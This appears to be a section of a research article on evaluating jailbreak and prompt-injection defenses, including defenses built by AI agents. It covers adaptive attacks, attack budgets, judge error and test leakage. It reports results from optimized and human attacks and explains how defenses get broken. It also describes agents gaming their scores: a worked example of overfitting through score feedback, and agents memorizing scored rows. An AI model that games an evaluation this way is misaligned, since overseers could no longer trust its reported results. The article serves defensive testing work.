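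Picking the best of many candidates can make this problem worse. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models wrote programs that look for patterns in DNA, and the researchers scored them on a small stand-in for the real benchmark. They then simulated picking the program with the best stand-in score from larger and larger pools, without revising the programs. In one pool, the chosen program did worse on the real benchmark as the pool grew, because the top scorer was increasingly likely to be a flawed program that happened to do well on the stand-in. In the other pool, which had no such programs, the chosen program's real score rose and then leveled off.

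In a search for jailbreak defenses, a model that refuses nearly everything is the equivalent of the flawed program, and a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain such a model.

### Six tests in order

The tests in this table are in order of how much a good result rules out.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, known attacks | The winner was lucky or had memorized the prompts | It recognizes only these attacks |
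| Unseen attack families | It recognizes only the attacks it was tuned on | It depends on the same kind of request or the same judge |
| Unseen benchmark | It depends on one benchmark's requests, format or judge | The attacks are still fixed texts |
| Audit that invents scenarios | It depends on published attack texts | The auditor has few turns and isn't looking for the weakest point |
| Attacker optimized against the frozen defense | A program with that method and budget can get past it | Another method, or more attempts, could work |
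| Informed human attackers | People who understand the defense can quickly get past it | Other people, more time or later ideas |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, distinguishes held-out attacks, which test whether a defense generalizes across a declared set of attacks, from an adaptive re-attack, which tests whether the defense has changed what an attacker can exploit.

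A defense can pass a later test and still fail an earlier one, as one of the Gemini classifiers did, so a tester should still run the tests that take little effort and judge the defense by its worst result. An unseen benchmark can also be easier than an unseen attack family, as InjecAgent seems to have been for the agents' prompt-injection training.

The last step is to have people attack the defense. Programs now outperform typical contestants, but people can try attacks that a program doesn't have. The human attackers should know the details of every defense in the system, as *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends, although its own competition didn't provide them.

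The next table places the earlier cases on this scale, by the hardest test in which each got a good result.

| Case | Hardest test with a good result | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 16 jailbreak defenses on Llama-3.1-8B | Known attacks | None in that study |
| Most of the twelve defenses re-tested in 2025 | Known attacks | Optimized attackers broke them |
| RPO | Known attacks | Weak on an unseen benchmark; optimized attackers broke it |
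| Eight defenses for two small agents | Known attacks | Optimized attackers broke them |
| Five defenses that stopped AgentDojo's fixed attacks in AutoDojo's tests | Known attacks | An optimized attacker got past four |
| Recent frontier models with no added defense | Known attacks, or one round of attack | Many rounds of adaptive attack broke them far more often |
| Agents' fixes tuned on one benchmark | That benchmark | Mostly failed on unseen benchmarks |
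| Agents' fixes tuned on Petri | Petri, which was also the target | None |
| Rule memory | New prompts | An adaptive attack with no reported rate |
| A3's jailbreak fix | New prompts from its own generator | None |
| HARD | New prompts | Little better than handcrafted rules against one adaptive attack |
| GuardrailAgent | New prompts | Only weak adaptive attacks |
| Gemini 2.5's injection training | Old injections aimed at unseen tools | One optimized attacker still succeeded about half the time or more |
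| DARWIN's filter | Unseen benchmarks | Missed a quarter of prompts from unseen attack families |
| HASTE | Unseen benchmark in familiar environments | None on the finished version |
| Agents' fixes tuned on several benchmarks | Audit that invents scenarios | None |
| MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment | The attackers they trained with | An outside attacker broke nearly every request |
| CoER | Its own attacker, retrained after the freeze | GPT-5.4's attacks still worked one time in seven |
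| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, whose attacks had also trained it | No outside adaptive attack |
| SecPO | Optimized attacker with its 2025 settings | No attack adapted to its new training |
| CoDeL | Outside adaptive attacks on a familiar benchmark | No human attackers |
| Gemini's warning, and the classifier that reads the request and response | Optimized attackers, in one scenario | No other scenario |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Weaker attacking agents | The strongest attacking agents broke a third of scenarios |
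| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | None | Agent-written attack programs broke most requests |
| 51 image defenses attacked by AI agents | Agents failed on most of them | Often only because the code was awkward to run |
| CaMeL-style policies | Optimized attackers | Loose policies and false answers remain a risk |
| Image defenses re-tested from 2017 to 2020 | Known attacks, or their developers' own adaptive attacks | Informed people got past 30 of 32 |
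| Adversarial training on images | Informed people, who roughly confirmed its score | The model still misclassified over half of attacked images |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Thousands of hours of human attack | A later automated attack found universal jailbreaks |

None of the defenses that AI agents wrote or tuned has a reported result against informed human attackers. Some were tested against optimized attackers, but the defenses' own developers had built or helped to build those attackers.

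### Freezing and disclosing the defense

The tester first writes down what the defense should stop and who might attack it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns a policy that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent this, with a list of the attackers the developer has in mind. Without such a requirement, the tester can't judge whether a 5% attack success rate is good or bad.

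The tester then freezes the defense by saving the exact weights, prompts, filters and thresholds. Chen and colleagues did something similar for training code, where their monitor approved one exact version and any edit required a new approval. If the claim is about an agent's method instead of one finished model, the tester needs to run the method several times and attack each resulting defense, because HASTE's results varied widely from run to run.

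Next, the attacker gets everything that describes the defense, which for an agent-designed defense should include the agent's notes and leaderboard as well as the code. These records list the attacks the agent tuned against, so they help the attacker guess what the agent neglected. The short papers that Chen and colleagues' agents wrote before training would be a good place for an attacker to start.

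Disclosure can change the result a lot even when the attacks stay the same. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares selecting attacks based only on the risk from the model with selecting them in a way that also takes the defense into account. It keeps the defense the same and measures the remaining risk on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Attacks selected without regard to the defense | Attacks selected with the defense in mind |
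|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

These figures are for the largest of three attack budgets. On Qwen, selecting with the defense in mind did worse at the two smaller budgets, and the paper doesn't count the gain on that model as large. A tester who tried only Qwen might have concluded that disclosure hardly matters.

An injection tuned to work on many tasks can also succeed on them partly by luck. Its success there overstates how well it will do elsewhere, so the tester should measure it on other tasks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of this kind that CAISI ran with the UK institute. The two teams wrote attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on the remaining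 ones. Against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. Testers don't need a second set of tasks when the attacker optimizes a separate attack for each request, because they are then measuring whether that particular request can be broken.

### Budgets and worst cases

The tester fixes the attacker's budget before starting and reports the success rate at several points within it. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% with the same model and the same attacks.

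In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether a search has run long enough by doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the search wasn't finished. They also recommend trying a new attack on a defense already known to be broken, or on a model that the tester has deliberately made weak. This second check is especially useful when the attacker is an AI agent, whose attack may fail only because of a bug.

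The main score is the per-request worst case, the share of requests on which at least one attacker broke the defense within the budget. Unlike an average across attacks, it doesn't fall when a developer pads the list with old attacks.

A single figure still doesn't show which injected requests got through. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and the attacks worked much better on some than on others. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* warns about candidates that raise the total score by damaging a part that matters. A defense's overall score could improve if it stopped many more harmless-looking injections but let through slightly more ransom attempts. The tester should therefore report results for each type of harm separately.

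### Checking the judge and the harmless requests

Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from a benchmark before they accepted it. A check of that size usually catches a bad judge. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, 25 responses will contain at least one mistake about 93% of the time. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is only about 40%, and an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts will often run into such mistakes. People should therefore read every attack that the judge counts as a success, as Nasr and colleagues did, and a sample of the failures.

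Most studies have tested too few harmless requests. If the undefended model refuses 2% of harmless prompts and the defended one refuses 4%, the refusal rate has doubled, but with 300 separate prompts for each model the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 prompts each, it would be clear. The set should include both ordinary questions on the subjects the defense covers and harmless prompts that look like attacks.

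Defenses can make agents worse in ways other than causing refusals. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test protocol for defenses that, like CaMeL, enforce rules outside the model. Besides successful attacks, it measures how much useful work the agent still does compared with an undefended one, how much the defense slows it down, and how often the defense asks the user to approve an action. Each approval request interrupts the user and gives the attacker a chance to trick them into saying yes. The attacker in this protocol knows the policy and may also disguise where data came from.

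After any change to the defense, the tester reruns the earlier attacks and then runs a new adaptive one.

A usable score lets readers tell what it covers, even if it is far less impressive than "0% on AgentDojo". For a made-up defense, it might read as follows. Two attack programs and five people, all with the defense's code, had 100 attempts at each of 200 requests. They succeeded on 46 requests (23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%), 31 of them within the first ten attempts. The defended model refused 2.3% of 2,000 harmless prompts, compared with 1.9% without the defense.

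### How a test becomes training data

An agent can overfit a test without seeing any of its prompts. Suppose a filter is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the agent learns only how many the filter judged correctly. The agent submits a worthless filter that scrambles each prompt's text into a number and blocks the prompt if that number is odd. This filter gets about 100 right, give or take 7. The agent submits 150 such filters, each with a different scrambling rule, then combines them by majority vote, reversing the vote of any filter that scored below 100.

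The combined filter will get about 75% of the test prompts right but only about 50% of new ones. The best single filter would have scored only about 59% on the test prompts. The extra points come from the 150 scores, each of which revealed a little about the correct answers.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which deals with agents that reuse their benchmarks, cites the Ladder, a remedy that Blum and Hardt proposed for contest leaderboards in 2015. The server reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so contestants learn nothing from small lucky gains.

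A stricter server returns only "pass" or "fail". If an agent gets five such results and learns nothing else about the test, it can end up with at most 2⁵ = 32 different final defenses. Luck can therefore raise its score by no more than picking the best of 32 defenses would, which is about 6 points in the example with 200 prompts. If the server returns 150 exact scores instead, this argument gives no useful limit.

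Ordinary research agents seem to overfit much less than these worst cases suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studied Claude-based agents on eight datasets and attributes this to the fact that their final strategies can be described briefly. A few familiar choices of model and settings can't encode the quirks of a particular test set. When the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

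A short description doesn't protect a defense from missing attacks, though, since "refuse any request that ends in gibberish" is also very short.

The same problem can arise when the test items are models. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for the best way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It saw only the prediction error on six models. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. An agent that tunes a defense against six attackers could likewise fail to improve it against a seventh.

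Telling the agent that a hidden test exists may discourage memorization. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two agents the same task, and one of them memorized the rows it was scored on. The memorizing stopped after the researchers added a paragraph telling the agents about a held-out set. The researchers recommend held-out evaluation by default. The data were Quran recitations, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

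Adaptive attacks also become less useful as a test if the agent can rerun them after every change. *The Attacker Moves Second* says that its attacks "should not be treated as a target for defenses". This advice is hard to follow, because a developer who learns of a successful attack will want to defend against it.

A practical compromise is to use two groups of attackers. The agent can call the first group without limit, and developers treat those results as training scores. The second group uses different models and methods, never interacts with the agent, and tests only the frozen defense. If an attacker in the second group succeeds and the developer gives the agent the details so it can repair the defense, that attacker joins the first group, and a different outside attacker has to run the next test. A developer with three outside attackers can therefore run about three such tests. Keeping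 the details secret lets the developer reuse the attacker but leaves the agent guessing about what to repair.

### Objections

A developer can limit the cost of testing, which is the most common objection, by running the expensive tests only on the finalists. An agent can produce hundreds of defenses in a few days, and paying people to attack them all would be expensive. The six tests run roughly from least to most expensive, so a developer can stop at the first clear failure. There's no reason to pay people to break a defense that already fails on an unseen benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body that includes the leading AI companies, lists internal safety teams, outside red teams, access programs for researchers, and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

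Nasr and colleagues also argue that an attack counts no matter how much compute it needs. In their view, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. This standard is reasonable for a company that protects millions of users. A university group can't always afford such an attack, and the honest course is then to report the smaller budget and claim less.

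Others object that adaptive tests don't allow fair comparisons. If each defense faces an attack written specifically for it, one may have a lower attack success rate only because its attacker made less effort. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) instead gives all the techniques in a category the same number of queries, picks the strongest, and keeps that budget when it tests defenses.

Ranking defenses fairly and making a credible claim of robustness require different tests, so a developer should run both. Testing each defense on the same attack suite at equal budgets shows which does better against known attacks. The result of an adaptive attack limits what the developer can claim about attackers in general. Running the adaptive attacker on the undefended model too shows how strong the attacker is, which helps a little with comparison.

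Some researchers think the attackers in these tests are unrealistic. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* allows only attackers who send a single message and can't see inside the model, and describes stronger assumptions as less applicable to practical systems. Many real attackers do know little about their target, but they may not need detailed knowledge. CAISI found that attacks written for AgentDojo's office tasks also worked in its travel, chat and banking environments. It is probably best to test several kinds of attacker and report a rate for each. The developer can then decide which rate matters for the product, and readers can disagree with that choice.

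The last objection is that the score goes out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls security evaluations "a continuously moving target". In the competition, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common, so a suite of attacks saved from weak models soon becomes too easy a test.

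Official guidance recommends repeated tests because scores go out of date. UK AISI recommends that developers plan regular reassessments before release and have third parties gather or review the evidence. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring similar documents, along with ways of turning test results into estimates of the remaining risk. A score reported with its date and the attacker used in the test fits into such an argument. When someone later finds a better attack, the developer should quote the new score, as Carlini and colleagues advise for any defense that follow-up work has weakened.

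*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) is evidence that some defenses withstand adaptive attacks, so adaptive tests can distinguish good defenses from bad ones. An attacking agent made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defensive set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking, and changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attempts.

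Those attempts weren't independent. If they had been, the true leak rate for this attacker would probably be below 0.02%. Keeping known secrets out of a reply is also much easier than recognizing every harmful answer. But the adaptive test did separate the one defense that worked from those that didn't.
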